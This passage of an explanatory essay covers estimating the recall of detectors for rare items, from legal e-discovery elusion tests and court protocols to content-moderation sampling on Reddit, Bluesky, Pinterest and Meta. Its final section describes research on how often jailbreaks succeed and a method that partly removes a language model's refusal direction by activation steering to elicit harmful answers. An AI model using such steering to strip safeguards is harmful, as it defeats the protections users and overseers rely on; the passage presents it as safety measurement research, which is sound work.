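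The searches failed mainly because people describe the same thing in different words. The lawyers wanted everything about a certain accident. Critics of what had happened called it an accident, but people who were involved, and perhaps to blame, wrote about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". One set of minutes opened with "We all know why we're here". The researchers followed one device's names from "trap correction" through four others, ending with "air truck", and stopped after more than 40 hours only because they ran out of time. The missed documents may have mattered more than the average relevant document, because the people with the most to hide had a reason to avoid the obvious words.

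One common word could return thousands of documents, so the searchers added words to shorten the list. Each added word lowered recall further by excluding some relevant documents. Blair and Maron give the example of a search that requires five words. If the searcher has a 70% chance of thinking of each word, and a relevant document has a 70% chance of containing it, the search finds 0.7¹⁰, or less than 3%, of the relevant documents.

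Precision was so high that the lawyers had no warning of this. Earlier tests of full-text searching had given good results, but on collections of fewer than 760 documents. Blair and Maron's test took eight people six months and cost almost half a million dollars.

### The elusion test

Lawyers now use a cheaper check. The *elusion rate* is the share of discarded documents that are in fact relevant, and an elusion test estimates it from a random sample. Suppose a party has a million documents. It produces 100,000, meaning that it hands them to the other side, and 80,000 of these are relevant. It discards the other 900,000. The test then has four steps:

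1. Draw 1,500 documents at random from the discards.
2. Have a lawyer who knows the case read them. The lawyer finds 15 relevant ones, so the estimated elusion rate is 15/1,500, or 1%.
3. Apply that rate to all the discards. One per cent of 900,000 is 9,000 missed documents.
4. Divide the relevant documents found by all the relevant documents. Recall is 80,000 / (80,000 + 9,000), or about 90%.

The same steps give a confidence interval for recall. For 15 relevant documents in a sample of 1,500, the exact 95% interval for the elusion rate is about 0.56% to 1.64%. That means between 5,000 and 14,800 missed documents, and recall between 84% and 94%. The calculation treats the 80,000 as known, but the party often estimates that number from a sample too, which widens the interval a little.

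Recall can be low even when the elusion rate is low, because the elusion rate is a share of the discarded documents and recall is a share of the relevant ones. If the party had produced only 1,000 relevant documents and the elusion rate were still 1%, it would have missed 9,000 and recall would be 10%. In an example from Ahmadia and colleagues, the elusion rate is 5% and recall is 55%.

The interval widens quickly as relevant documents become rarer. Ahmadia and colleagues describe a collection of 500,000 documents, of which about 2%, or 10,000, are relevant. A sample of 1,500 discards contains 10 relevant documents, which puts recall at 67%, with an interval from 41% to 83%. Part of this width is avoidable because it comes from basing the calculation on the estimated total of 10,000, although they call it an unavoidable result of the low prevalence. If the party also checked its production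 and confirmed that it had found about 6,700 relevant documents, the same sample would give an interval of roughly 53% to 80%.

A party can also sample the whole collection, as in Shang and colleagues' email test. Dimm, in *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing* (2017), calculates that estimating recall to within five percentage points takes about 400 relevant documents. A lawyer would have to read 4,000 documents to find that many if 10% of the collection is relevant, and 40,000 if 1% is.

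Both methods also depend on how accurately a person judges the sampled documents. Dimm warns that a reader may mark relevant documents as irrelevant when nearly all the documents they see are irrelevant. In an elusion test, every such mistake raises the estimate of recall. Sampling the whole collection reduces the problem, because a reader who is too strict will also reject some documents that the party produced.

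### What an empty sample proves

Sometimes the sample contains no relevant documents at all. The party can't conclude that it missed none, but it can work out the highest elusion rate that would still have a reasonable chance of producing an empty sample. If the true rate is *p*, each randomly chosen discard has a probability of 1 − *p* of being irrelevant, and *n* of them are all irrelevant with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

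(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, which leaves

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 discards with no relevant document, the elusion rate could still be as high as 1%. The limit on the elusion rate also sets a minimum for recall:

recall ≥ relevant items found / (relevant items found + 3 × discarded items / n)

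In the lawsuit with 900,000 discards, if a sample of 1,500 contained no relevant documents, the elusion rate would be at most 0.2%, or 1,800 documents. Recall would then be at least 80,000/81,800, or 98%, which would satisfy almost any court.

The same arithmetic is useless for the chatbot service with 10 million conversations a day, where the detector catches 60 harmful conversations and leaves 9,999,000 unflagged. If reviewers read 3,000 of the unflagged conversations and find nothing harmful, the rate of misses could still be as high as 0.1%. That would be about 10,000 misses, which would put recall at 60/10,060, or 0.6%. Reviewers could find nothing whether the detector was good or terrible. A sample of 3,000 has a 99% chance of containing no misses if there are 40 in total, as in the original example, and a 30% chance if there are 4,000, which would put recall at 1.5%.

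Reading more conversations narrows the estimate of recall slowly. To show that recall was at least 50%, the reviewers would have to read about half a million unflagged conversations from that day without finding one miss. At a minute each, that would take one person about four years. They would also probably fail, because half a million conversations would contain two of the 40 misses on average. Spreading the reading over a year doesn't help much either. At 3,000 conversations a day, they could expect to find about four misses, and if they found four, the interval for recall would run from 39% to 86%. By then the company would probably have changed the detector, and users might have changed what they write.

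The difference comes from prevalence. In the lawsuit, nearly 9% of the documents are relevant, so the found documents remain the majority even if a modest share of the discarded ones are relevant. In the chatbot example, one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, so missed conversations can outnumber caught ones many times over even when their share of the unflagged conversations is too small for any practical sample to detect. Elusion tests work well when prevalence is several per cent, which lawyers can often arrange by choosing whose files to collect.

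Some lawyers accept a review only if a sample of the discarded documents contains no relevant ones. Dimm shows that this "accept-on-zero" test rejects many good reviews. If the sample is just large enough that a review with 70% recall has at most a 2.5% chance of passing, a review with 90% recall fails about seven times in ten. The result can also depend on whether the reviewer marks a single doubtful document as relevant.

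### Testing until a sample passes

A party that fails a test will usually search some more and test again. A sample can pass because the review has improved or because the sample happened to contain few misses, and each new test is another chance to pass by luck. Suppose an inadequate review has a 5% chance of passing each test. If the party draws a new sample each time and the review stays the same, it has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts and a 64% chance in twenty. Real reviews improve between attempts, because lawyers use the failed samples as training data, but the final figure still tends to make the review look better than it is. Bagdouri, Webber and colleagues warn in *Towards Minimizing the Annotation Cost of Certified Text Classification* (2013) that this bias may be unacceptable when someone has to certify a classifier to a court.

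*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) shows that the bias arises even with a single sample if the party keeps checking it. In the reviews it studies, software keeps choosing the next documents for people to read until someone decides to stop. A common rule is to label a random sample in advance, track the share of its relevant documents that the review has reached, and stop once that share meets the target. Suppose the sample contains 10 relevant documents and the target is 50%. The review stops when it reaches the fifth. On average, the fifth of 10 randomly placed documents lies 5/11 of the way through all the relevant ones, so average recall is 45%, not 50%. With a target of 80%, average recall is 73%. Larger samples shrink this bias, but the review can still stop well short of its target by chance.

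Their solution is to decide in advance how many of the sample's relevant documents the review must reach, and to set that number high enough to allow for luck. For 95% confidence that recall is at least 80%, the requirements include:

| Relevant documents in the sample | Number the review must reach | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 100% |
| 50 | 45 | 90% |
| 158 | 135 | 85% |
| 457 | 380 | 83% |

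Fourteen is the smallest sample that works. If recall were 80%, the chance of having reached all 14 documents would be 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%. With 13 documents it would be 5.5%, just over the limit. In most reviews, a small sample adds more work than it saves, because the party may have to read a huge number of extra documents to reach the last sampled one. In one of the nine reviews that Lewis and colleagues simulated, the worst-case cost was 14 times higher with a sample of 14 than with a sample of 30.

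A company could set a detector's threshold the same way. It would collect a random sample of 50 harmful conversations and lower the threshold until the detector flagged 45 of them. Collecting the sample would be hard. If one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, finding even 14 means reading about 1.4 million.

Dimm avoids the bias of repeated testing by fixing every stage in advance. The party first samples 25 relevant documents. The review passes if it found at least 24 of them and fails if it found 14 or fewer. If the result is in between, the party enlarges the sample to 50, and if the result is still in between, to 100, 200 and finally 400, with new limits at each stage. Dimm chose the limits so that a review with less than 70% recall has at most a 2.5% chance of passing at any point. A review with 90% recall needs about 50 relevant documents on average, instead of 400.

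Statisticians call such methods sequential testing. *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (2026) explains that they need special limits because the chance of a false result eventually approaches 100% if an analyst repeats an ordinary test with a 5% error rate after every new observation. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) applies sequential methods to the evaluation of AI models, where they can save testing time. Users still have to decide how large a gap in performance they will accept.

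AI developers, like lawyers, can easily keep testing until a sample passes. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (2026) describes a tool that disguises personal details before documents go to an outside language model. Its developers tested each version on a new set of documents, studied the errors and built another version. They recognised that this meant continuing until a set passed, so they declared in advance that the seventh set would be the last and that they would publish its result. The tool did not meet every threshold on that set. Companies seldom disclose how many tests preceded the one they publish, so readers usually can't tell how much luck contributed to the result.

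### A protocol with a court's approval

Parties often negotiate the test before the review is finished. One influential version comes from the United States District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018). When a party has used software to exclude documents, the order requires a random sample of 3,000, in three parts:

- 500 from the documents that the review identified as relevant;
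- 500 from those that a human reviewer marked as irrelevant;
- 2,000 from those that the software excluded and nobody read.

The party mixes the three parts, and a lawyer who knows the subject labels all 3,000 documents without knowing which pile each came from. This protects against the lenient reading that Dimm worries about. The party then scales up the results from each part to the size of its pile (a form of stratified sampling) and calculates recall.

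Suppose the review identified 100,000 documents as relevant, reviewers rejected another 100,000, and the software excluded 800,000. The lawyer finds 400, 10 and 20 relevant documents in the three samples. These counts suggest that the party found about 80,000 relevant documents, its reviewers wrongly rejected 2,000, and the software wrongly excluded 8,000. Estimated recall is 80,000/90,000, or 89%, with a 95% interval of about 85% to 93%. The order's formula gives the 89% figure but not the interval.

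Taking separate samples of the documents that reviewers rejected and those that the software discarded shows how many misses came from each. In the legal example, reviewers account for a fifth of the misses. A company with an escalation rule could do the same check with little extra work by having someone reread a blind sample of the flagged conversations that reviewers dismissed.

The other side receives the lawyer's label for every sampled document and a copy of each relevant document the review missed, unless it is legally privileged. Weiner and Backhouse (2019), of the law firm Littler, link the attention the order received to the question of disclosing such samples and coding decisions. The disclosure lets an opponent judge whether the missed documents matter, which it couldn't do from a percentage alone. If many important documents remain, the party has to continue its review and may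 have to repeat the test. Repeating the test brings back the stopping bias, but the order reduces the danger because no recall figure guarantees a pass. If the parties disagree, a court-appointed expert decides. A *Validation Protocol Order* (2020) in another federal case uses almost the same wording.

The order applies only to documents that remain after keyword searches and other filters, and it assumes that the parties have already settled whether that collection is complete. If keywords removed 40% of the relevant documents and the review found 80% of the rest, the test would show 80% recall, even though the party had found only 48% of all the relevant documents. The documents missed in Blair and Maron's study could have been lost at this stage. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a 2025 case over insulin prices in which both sides accepted the need for a test but disagreed about which documents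 it should cover.

### How much recall is enough

The *Broiler Chicken* order describes a recall estimate of about 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review. It adds that, depending on what the review missed, a lower figure may be acceptable or a higher one inadequate. Ahmadia and colleagues argue that the target should depend on the stakes, and reject the common belief that a review is complete at 75% or 80%. They report that in a 2024 case against Uber, the court required the company to disclose its recall but declined to set a minimum.

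Reading every document by hand would not guarantee better recall than a 75% target. Ahmadia and colleagues cite research in which human reviewers missed between 20% and 75% of the relevant documents. Raising recall also becomes steadily more expensive, because the remaining relevant documents are further apart. In *FOMO*, Roitblat (2021) asks whether the 20% of relevant documents that a search misses are worth the effort of finding, and examines whether they contain topics that the other 80% do not. *Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery* (2022) estimates the chance of such a new topic at different levels of recall.

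The argument is sound if a review misses documents at random. With 80% recall, a review would then have a 0.03% chance of missing every document on a topic that appears in five. Blair and Maron's results suggest that misses are often not random. One group of people may use words that the search doesn't cover, so the review can miss all five documents for the same reason. The argument also depends on documents repeating one another. Two emails may prove the same fact, so finding one can be enough, but catching one person who is planning violence doesn't make up for missing another.

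People also disagree about how much to trust the estimates. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) accuses vendors and commentators of having "grossly exaggerated" the accuracy of recall estimates from samples. Some of the confusion comes from applying one quantity's margin of error to another. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which are enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points. But two percentage points of 900,000 discards is 18,000 documents, enough to lower recall in the earlier lawsuit example from 90% to 75%.

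Lewis and colleagues note that courts have punished parties for missing their stated targets. Ahmadia and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent not to commit to a target before the review, or at least to include a way of changing it later. Either approach protects the searching party if the collection proves unexpectedly difficult, but it also lets the party see its result before agreeing on what counts as success.

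## How social platforms sample what their classifiers did not flag

European law gives users of a social network a limited right to information, but they can't insist on a test like the one in the *Broiler Chicken* case. The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires online platforms to publish reports on how they moderate content. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the European Union report every six months. Most others report once a year, and small companies are exempt. A platform that moderates automatically must publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of its software.

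Plain accuracy is almost useless for judging a detector of rare harms. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) work out what a platform would have to do to report recall instead, and try it on part of Reddit.

### What "accuracy" could mean

The Act doesn't define accuracy. Wei and colleagues argue that platforms should report precision and recall, because the two correspond to rights that the law has to balance. A platform removes a lot of lawful speech when its precision is low, and leaves up a lot of illegal content, such as hate speech, when its recall is low. Their argument is not a ruling, and it relies partly on the guidelines behind a different law, the EU's AI Act. Those guidelines state that accuracy may not be the best measure for every use.

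A platform also has to decide what counts as harmful. It could test its software against the law, but legal definitions vary between countries, and someone would have to turn them into instructions that reviewers without legal training can follow. Its own community rules are already written that way. But if a platform measures recall against its own rules, it can raise recall by narrowing them.

Measured recall also depends on whether a platform samples all visible content or only posts that users reported. Sampling reported posts takes less reviewing because a larger share of them is harmful, but it misses anything nobody reported. Wei and colleagues warn that companies could choose whichever measure makes them look best.

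The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) has since required platforms to use a common template, starting with data from July 2025. Reports in the new format include accuracy, precision and recall for each service and language. A recall figure still means little unless the reader knows which items the platform tested and who judged them.

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the first transparency reports from eight large social networks and found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness at all eight. Even some simple numbers were implausible. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. The Act also requires platforms to record each moderation decision in a public database, and these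 eight filed 630 million records in six months. The records cover only content that a platform acted on, so they don't show how many harmful posts stayed up.

### Sampling by score

To find out what a classifier missed, someone has to label posts it did not flag. A simple random sample requires many more labels as misses become rarer. Wei and colleagues calculate that estimating a rate to within 20% of its value, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,500 labels if the rate is 5.9%, 9,500 if it is 1%, and 96,000 if it is 0.1%. In the chatbot example, where 4 in every million unflagged conversations are harmful, the same formula gives 24 million labels, more than twice the number of conversations in a day.

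*Stratified sampling* can reduce the cost. It has four steps:

1. A model gives every unflagged item a score for how likely it is to be harmful.
2. The platform divides the items into groups, called strata, by score.
3. People label a random sample from each group, reading a larger share of the high-scoring groups.
4. Each label gets a weight equal to the inverse of the item's chance of selection. If people read one item in ten from a group, each miss they find there counts as ten.

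The estimate adds up the groups:

estimated misses = Σ Nₕ × mₕ / nₕ

recall = items caught / (items caught + estimated misses)

Here *Nₕ* is the number of items in group *h*, *nₕ* is the number people labelled, and *mₕ* is the number of misses they found. Statisticians call this kind of weighting the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Leipus (2026), in *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms*, warns that an unweighted sample rich in suspicious items can overstate the true rate by orders of magnitude. The weights work only if every item has a nonzero chance of selection and the platform knows that chance. If people read only high-scoring items, weighting cannot account for misses among the rest.

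The scoring model doesn't have to be good for the estimate to be right on average, because people make the final judgement. A poor model just saves fewer labels. For a fixed number of labels, the most precise estimate comes from giving each group a share proportional to

Nₕ × √(pₕ × (1 − pₕ))

where *pₕ* is the share of the group that is harmful. Large groups get more labels, and so do mixed ones, while a group that is nearly all harmless or nearly all harmful needs few for its size. Nobody knows *pₕ* in advance, so Wei and colleagues label a small pilot sample from each group first. They add one imaginary harmful item and one imaginary harmless item to each pilot, so that a group with no misses in its pilot still gets some labels.

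Even dividing items into two groups, flagged and unflagged, can reduce the number of labels needed. Shang and colleagues calculate that for a Yahoo email classifier with 56% recall, labeling 265 flagged and 4,340 unflagged emails would give a margin of error of 5 points. A simple random sample would need about 7,700 emails for the same margin.

Wei and colleagues tested finer divisions on 1.7 million comments from news sites, all already labelled by people, of which 5.9% were toxic. They built a crude filter from ten keywords, which caught only 33% of the toxic comments. Its accuracy was nearly 95%, hardly better than the 94.1% that a filter would score by removing nothing. They then hid the labels and tried to estimate the filter's recall by revealing as few as possible. The best version of stratified sampling needed about half as many labels as a simple random sample, but the worst versions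 saved none.

### Six forums on Reddit

For the real test, Wei and colleagues searched December 2022 comments from six Reddit forums for personal attacks, which most of the forums prohibit. They divided each forum's visible comments into eight equal groups by score and labelled 50 from each group, or 400 per forum.

| Forum | Visible comments that are attacks | Comments removed | Recall, at most | Labels saved by stratifying |
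|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/politics | 7.0% | 0.8% | 10% | 26% |
| r/AskReddit | 4.8% | 0.7% | 13% | 33% |
| r/wow | 4.3% | 0.8% | 15% | 15% |
| r/pcmasterrace | 4.0% | 0.9% | 18% | 42% |
| r/sex | 3.0% | 2.1% | 41% | 30% |
| r/legaladvice | 1.5% | 7.7% | 84% | 33% |

The recall figures are upper bounds because the researchers couldn't read the removed comments and counted every removal as a correctly caught attack. The low figures are therefore more informative than the high one. In r/politics, about nine in ten attacks stayed up even on this assumption. In r/legaladvice, moderators remove many comments for being off topic, so true recall could be far below 84%. The figures also count removals by human moderators, whereas the Act requires information about automated tools.

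The study's confidence intervals look too narrow. The r/legaladvice figure is based on only six attacks among 400 labelled comments. A simple random sample with that result would give an interval of 72% to 94% for the ceiling, and stratifying would narrow it only a little, but the published interval is 81% to 86%. The r/politics figure would still be low with a wider interval, because its ceiling would be no more than about 14%.

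### Misses with low scores

Personal attacks are common enough for 400 labels to find some. Stratified sampling is much less reliable for rare harms. In the chatbot example, the detector has caught 60 harmful conversations, and 9,999,000 unflagged ones remain. Suppose that a model gives 10,000 of these a high score, and reviewers label 6,000 in all:

| Score | Conversations | Labels | Misses found | Weight of each miss | Estimated misses |
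|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10,000 | 1,000 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| Low | 9,989,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 1,998 | 0 |

The estimated number of misses is 30, so estimated recall is 60/90, or 67%. But by the rule of three, finding no misses in 5,000 labels from the low-scoring group is compatible with a miss rate as high as 3/5,000 in that group. At that rate, there would be about 6,000 more misses, and recall would be about 1%.

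The upper part of that range is plausible on this evidence. If 1,000 harmful conversations had low scores, true recall would be under 6%, yet the reviewers would have a 61% chance of finding none of them. Finding just one would count as 1,998 misses and lower the estimate of recall from 67% to 3%.

The usual formula for the margin of error hides this problem because it calculates each group's uncertainty from the misses found there. A group with no misses found therefore adds no uncertainty. In this example, the formula would give a lower bound of about 48% for recall. An analyst who relied on it would be assuming that the low-scoring conversations were clean, which is what the sample was supposed to check.

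Labelling more high-scoring conversations can't fix this. To put an upper bound of 60 on the low-scoring misses, reviewers would have to read about half a million low-scoring conversations without finding a miss, roughly the number they would need without any scores. Stratifying saves work only where the score separates harmful items from harmless ones. If the scoring model resembles the detector, it will probably give low scores to the harms the detector missed, such as the private code of shapes and colours that one Ash user invented. A different kind of model may catch some of these, but sampling guided by a score can't rule out harms that don't raise the score.

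### A random sample of Bluesky

Bluesky publishes both its users' posts and its moderators' labels, so outsiders can check its moderation. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* used a simple random sample of 1,000 posts from everything published in 2025. Two of the study's authors judged each post against Bluesky's policies, and a third settled disagreements. They found 27 harmful posts, of which Bluesky had labelled 6.

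| Kind of harm | Harmful posts | Labelled by Bluesky | Recall | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds that software mainly labels, such as pornography | 10 | 6 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| Kinds that staff mainly label, such as threats and rudeness | 17 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 20% |
| All | 27 | 6 | 22% | 9% to 42% |

The intervals are wide, but even the upper bound of the overall interval is below half. The zero for staff probably reflects limited coverage more than poor judgement, since moderators seldom see a post that nobody has reported. Bluesky is also slow, applying its labels for rude, intolerant or threatening posts a median of 8 to 13 days after posting.

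The result also depends on the judgments of the two authors, who agreed on 91% of posts across this sample and a second one of 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.80, where 1 is perfect. That is good agreement for this kind of task, but small errors matter when harmful posts are rare. If the authors wrongly marked just 1% of the harmless posts as harmful, about 10 of the 21 apparent misses would be false, and recall would be 35%. The authors also read replies without the preceding posts, which makes rudeness hard to judge.

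The second sample shows how weighting can change a precision estimate. The researchers drew about 111 posts for each of nine labels and agreed with Bluesky on 83.7% of them. The sample counted each label equally, but Bluesky had applied its pornography label to 7.4 million posts and its self-harm label to only 10,000. Agreement was 100% for pornography and 51% for the much rarer rudeness label. Weighting each label by the number of posts that carried it would raise precision to about 95%.

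To learn why the software missed harmful posts, the researchers searched 40 million posts for unlabelled ones that resembled 336 labelled images. They ran the results through a public version of Bluesky's rules, which flagged 47, then read the other 289 and found 36 that were harmful. The image classifier had produced a warning for all 36, but the deterministic rules, working as written, discarded it. In 22 cases, the score for the harm was fairly high but below a fixed threshold. In the other 14, the classifier had given a high score to a category that no rule used.

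One in eight of the posts that the researchers read in this search was a miss, compared with 4 in 1,000 for the same kinds of harm in the random sample. The result can't serve as a lower bound on lost recall, though the study treats it as one, because the 36 posts are a share of hand-picked lookalikes, and nobody knows what share of all harmful posts such lookalikes make up.

### Prevalence at Pinterest and Meta

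Pinterest samples its own platform every day, using a language model to do most of the labelling. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that had run for more than a year. Each day it draws between 10,000 and 100,000 items for each policy in their examples. Instead of dividing items into groups, it gives each one its own chance of selection, in proportion to

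views × (risk score + ε)

The small constant *ε* keeps every item's chance of selection above zero, and a new item with no score gets the day's median score. Each label then counts in inverse proportion to its item's chance of selection, as in stratified sampling. For the same number of labels, sampling with the risk score found 6 to 11 times as many harmful items as sampling by views alone.

A platform can skew its sample too heavily toward high-scoring items. Dobi and colleagues simulated this by raising the score to increasing powers, which concentrated the sample on the most suspicious items. Sampling by the unmodified score made the confidence interval 46% narrower than sampling without the score. With the fourth power, a fifth of the sample was harmful, but the interval was almost three times as wide as with the unmodified score, because a few low-scoring items had such large weights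 that they dominated the estimate.

Pinterest's result is prevalence, the share of views that went to harmful content, not recall. Meta's page *Prevalence* describes a similar measure for Facebook and Instagram. Reviewers label a sample of views, and Meta might report that between 18 and 20 of every 10,000 views showed nudity that broke its rules. For rare violations, Meta gives only an upper limit, such as at most 4 in 10,000 views for terrorist propaganda in its example. A simple random sample of 7,500 views with no violations would establish about the same limit. The measurement excludes private conversations on Messenger and Instagram.

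Counting views is a sensible way to measure harm, since a post that a million people see matters more than one that nobody sees. But prevalence describes only what remains after moderation, so the same prevalence is compatible with almost any recall. Suppose two platforms each have a million visible posts, of which 1,000 are harmful. If the first platform's detector caught 9,000 other harmful posts and the second's caught 111, their recall is 90% and about 10%.

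Wei and colleagues suspect that large platforms already calculate recall internally by combining prevalence with the number of removals. Both numbers have to be in the same unit, but platforms usually count removals in posts, while Meta and Pinterest measure prevalence in views, and nobody knows how many views a removed post would have received. A platform that wanted to publish recall could reweight its labelled prevalence sample to represent posts instead of views, then use it to estimate how many harmful posts were left up.

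### When the labeller makes mistakes

Language models have made labels much cheaper. Dobi and colleagues report that their system labels more than a million items a day, at a cost about 95% lower than human review. At that price, a company might consider skipping sampling and having a model read everything the detector did not flag.

For rare harms, the model's false alarms would far outnumber the real cases. If 10 items in a million are harmful, a labeller with a false-positive rate of 0.1% marks about 1,000 harmless items as harmful. Even if it also finds all 10 harmful ones, its count is about a hundred times too high. In the chatbot example, the same labeller would report about 10,000 misses that were not real, and recall would appear to be 0.6% instead of 60%.

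The size of the error follows from a simple formula. If *r* is the labeller's own recall and *f* is its false-positive rate, then

measured prevalence = r × true prevalence + f × (1 − true prevalence)

False alarms can distort the estimate more than missed harmful items can. A labeller that misses 10% of harmful items lowers the estimate by 10%, however rare the harm is, while false alarms can multiply it many times over. Pinterest therefore adjusts its instructions to the model mainly to reduce false alarms, while keeping recall above a minimum.

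Rearranging the formula gives a correction, which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

To estimate *r* and *f*, Pinterest sends a random subsample of each day's sample to human reviewers. It draws the subsample with the same known probabilities as the main sample, because the model may make more mistakes on popular or risky items than on the clear-cut examples in a standard test set. Pinterest normally shows the uncorrected figure on its internal dashboards and applies the correction when *f* reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence.

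The correction works well for moderately rare harms. If true prevalence is 0.1%, *f* is 0.1% and *r* is 90%, the measured figure is 0.19%, and the formula corrects it to 0.1%. With 10 harmful items in a million, the correction fails unless the platform knows *f* almost exactly. If reviewers estimate *f* as 0.09% instead of 0.1%, the corrected count is about 120 instead of 10. If they estimate it as 0.11%, the count is negative. Wei and colleagues calculate that even estimating a rate of 0.1% to within a tenth of its value takes about 384,000 human labels.

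Having people check everything the labeller marked is more practical. They would read about 1,010 items instead of a million and could discard nearly all the false alarms. But they would not see the harmful items the labeller missed. Finding those requires sampling what it labelled harmless, which is the original problem again, one step later.

Human labels contain errors too. In Pinterest's tests, a majority vote of three reviewers beat a single reviewer by about three percentage points on both precision and recall. Meta may have two people label the same item, with a third to break ties.

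### Changes from week to week

Daily measurement is better at detecting a change than at establishing the true level. Pinterest averages its estimates over seven days and compares one week with another. If errors on different days are independent, this comparison can usually detect a change of about three-quarters of the daily margin of error. A daily margin of 8% of the prevalence is therefore enough to detect a 6% change between weeks. Dobi and colleagues treat this as a best case, because errors on neighbouring days are often related.

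Averaging doesn't remove the labeller's false alarms, which can also make a real change look smaller. In the example with a true prevalence of 0.1%, a doubling of harmful views would raise the measured figure from 0.19% to 0.28%, an increase of 47%. Switching to a different labelling model could also look like a sudden rise or fall in harm, because recall varies between models. Among the individual models that Pinterest tested, recall ranged from 14 points below that of a single human reviewer to 8 points above it. Pinterest fixes the model version where it can. When an alert goes off, it relabels the same items and sends the most influential ones to experts before accepting the change as real.

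A real rise in prevalence can mean people posted more harmful content or that the detector caught a smaller share of it. Removal counts help tell these apart. If a detector keeps catching 60 harmful posts a day while the number left up doubles, its recall has fallen, even if nobody knows exactly what it was before.

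## Estimating failures too rare to find by sampling

Pinterest's reviewers can label only what people have already posted. Researchers studying a language model can also run it as often as they like, and alter it so that it fails more often. Two studies estimate the rates of failures that ordinary sampling would rarely find. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to a particular question. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often jailbreaks, attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, succeed across a population of users. SCARCE uses a detector's recall to calculate the failure rate, so an error in the recall causes an error in the failure rate.

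### Importance sampling

Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to a certain question once in 10,000 attempts. Estimating that rate to within 20% would take about a million attempts, enough to produce 100 harmful answers.

Importance sampling takes answers from an altered version of the model that often gives harmful ones. It then weights each harmful answer by how likely it was under the real model, compared with the altered one:

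estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ wᵢ × hᵢ

wᵢ = p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here *n* is the number of answers, and *hᵢ* is 1 if answer *xᵢ* is harmful and 0 if it is not. The real model gives that answer with probability *p(xᵢ)* and the altered model with probability *q(xᵢ)*. If the altered model makes a harmful answer 5,000 times as likely, each occurrence counts as 1/5,000 of a failure.

In this example, the model can give two kinds of harmful answer, A and B:

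| Answer | Probability, real model | Probability, altered model | Weight | Expected number in 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, kind A | 0.00002 | 0.10 | 0.0002 | 10 |
| Harmful, kind B | 0.00008 | 0.40 | 0.0002 | 40 |
| Harmless | 0.9999 | 0.50 | not needed | 50 |

The 50 harmful answers add up to 50 × 0.0002 = 0.01, and dividing by 100 gives 0.0001, the correct rate. The margin of error is about 20%, so 100 answers from the altered model estimate the rate as precisely as a million from the real one.

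This works well because the altered model produces A and B in the same proportions as the real one. Suppose another altered model gives A half the time but B only once in 1,000 answers. A then has a weight of 0.00004 and B has a weight of 0.08. In nine out of ten samples of 100 answers, B never appears, and the estimate is about 0.00002, a fifth of the true rate. If B appears once, it adds 0.0008, and the estimate is about eight times the true rate. The average over many samples is still correct, but no single sample of 100 gives an estimate close to the true rate.

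A sample without B also looks reliable. Every harmful answer in it has the same weight, so the usual formula gives a margin of error of about 20% around a figure that is five times too low. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) warns against using the variation within a sample to judge whether the estimate has settled. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about language models, where researchers cannot tell from the weights they observe whether they have missed some kinds of failure.

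A wrong weight biases the estimate, and more samples won't correct it. If someone using the first altered model underestimated the real probability of B by a factor of ten, the estimate would fall to 0.000028. Researchers with full access to a language model can avoid this error because the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word), and multiplying these gives the probability of a whole answer. But multiplying also compounds small differences between the real and altered models. If the real model gives each of an answer's 200 tokens a probability 5% higher than the altered model does, the answer's weight is about 17,000.

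### Making a safe model unsafe

Angell and colleagues first show why one answer per question is a poor safety test. They put 313 harmful questions to five models, without any tricks to get past refusals, and compared each model's most predictable answer to each question with 10,000 randomly sampled ones.

| Model | Questions with a harmful answer in one attempt | Questions with at least one in 10,000 attempts |
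|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

They build the altered model with activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it writes. They record these signals for harmful and harmless requests and take the difference between the two averages to get a direction associated with refusing. They then partly remove this direction. Removing more of it produces more harmful answers, but those answers may be ones the original model would almost never give.

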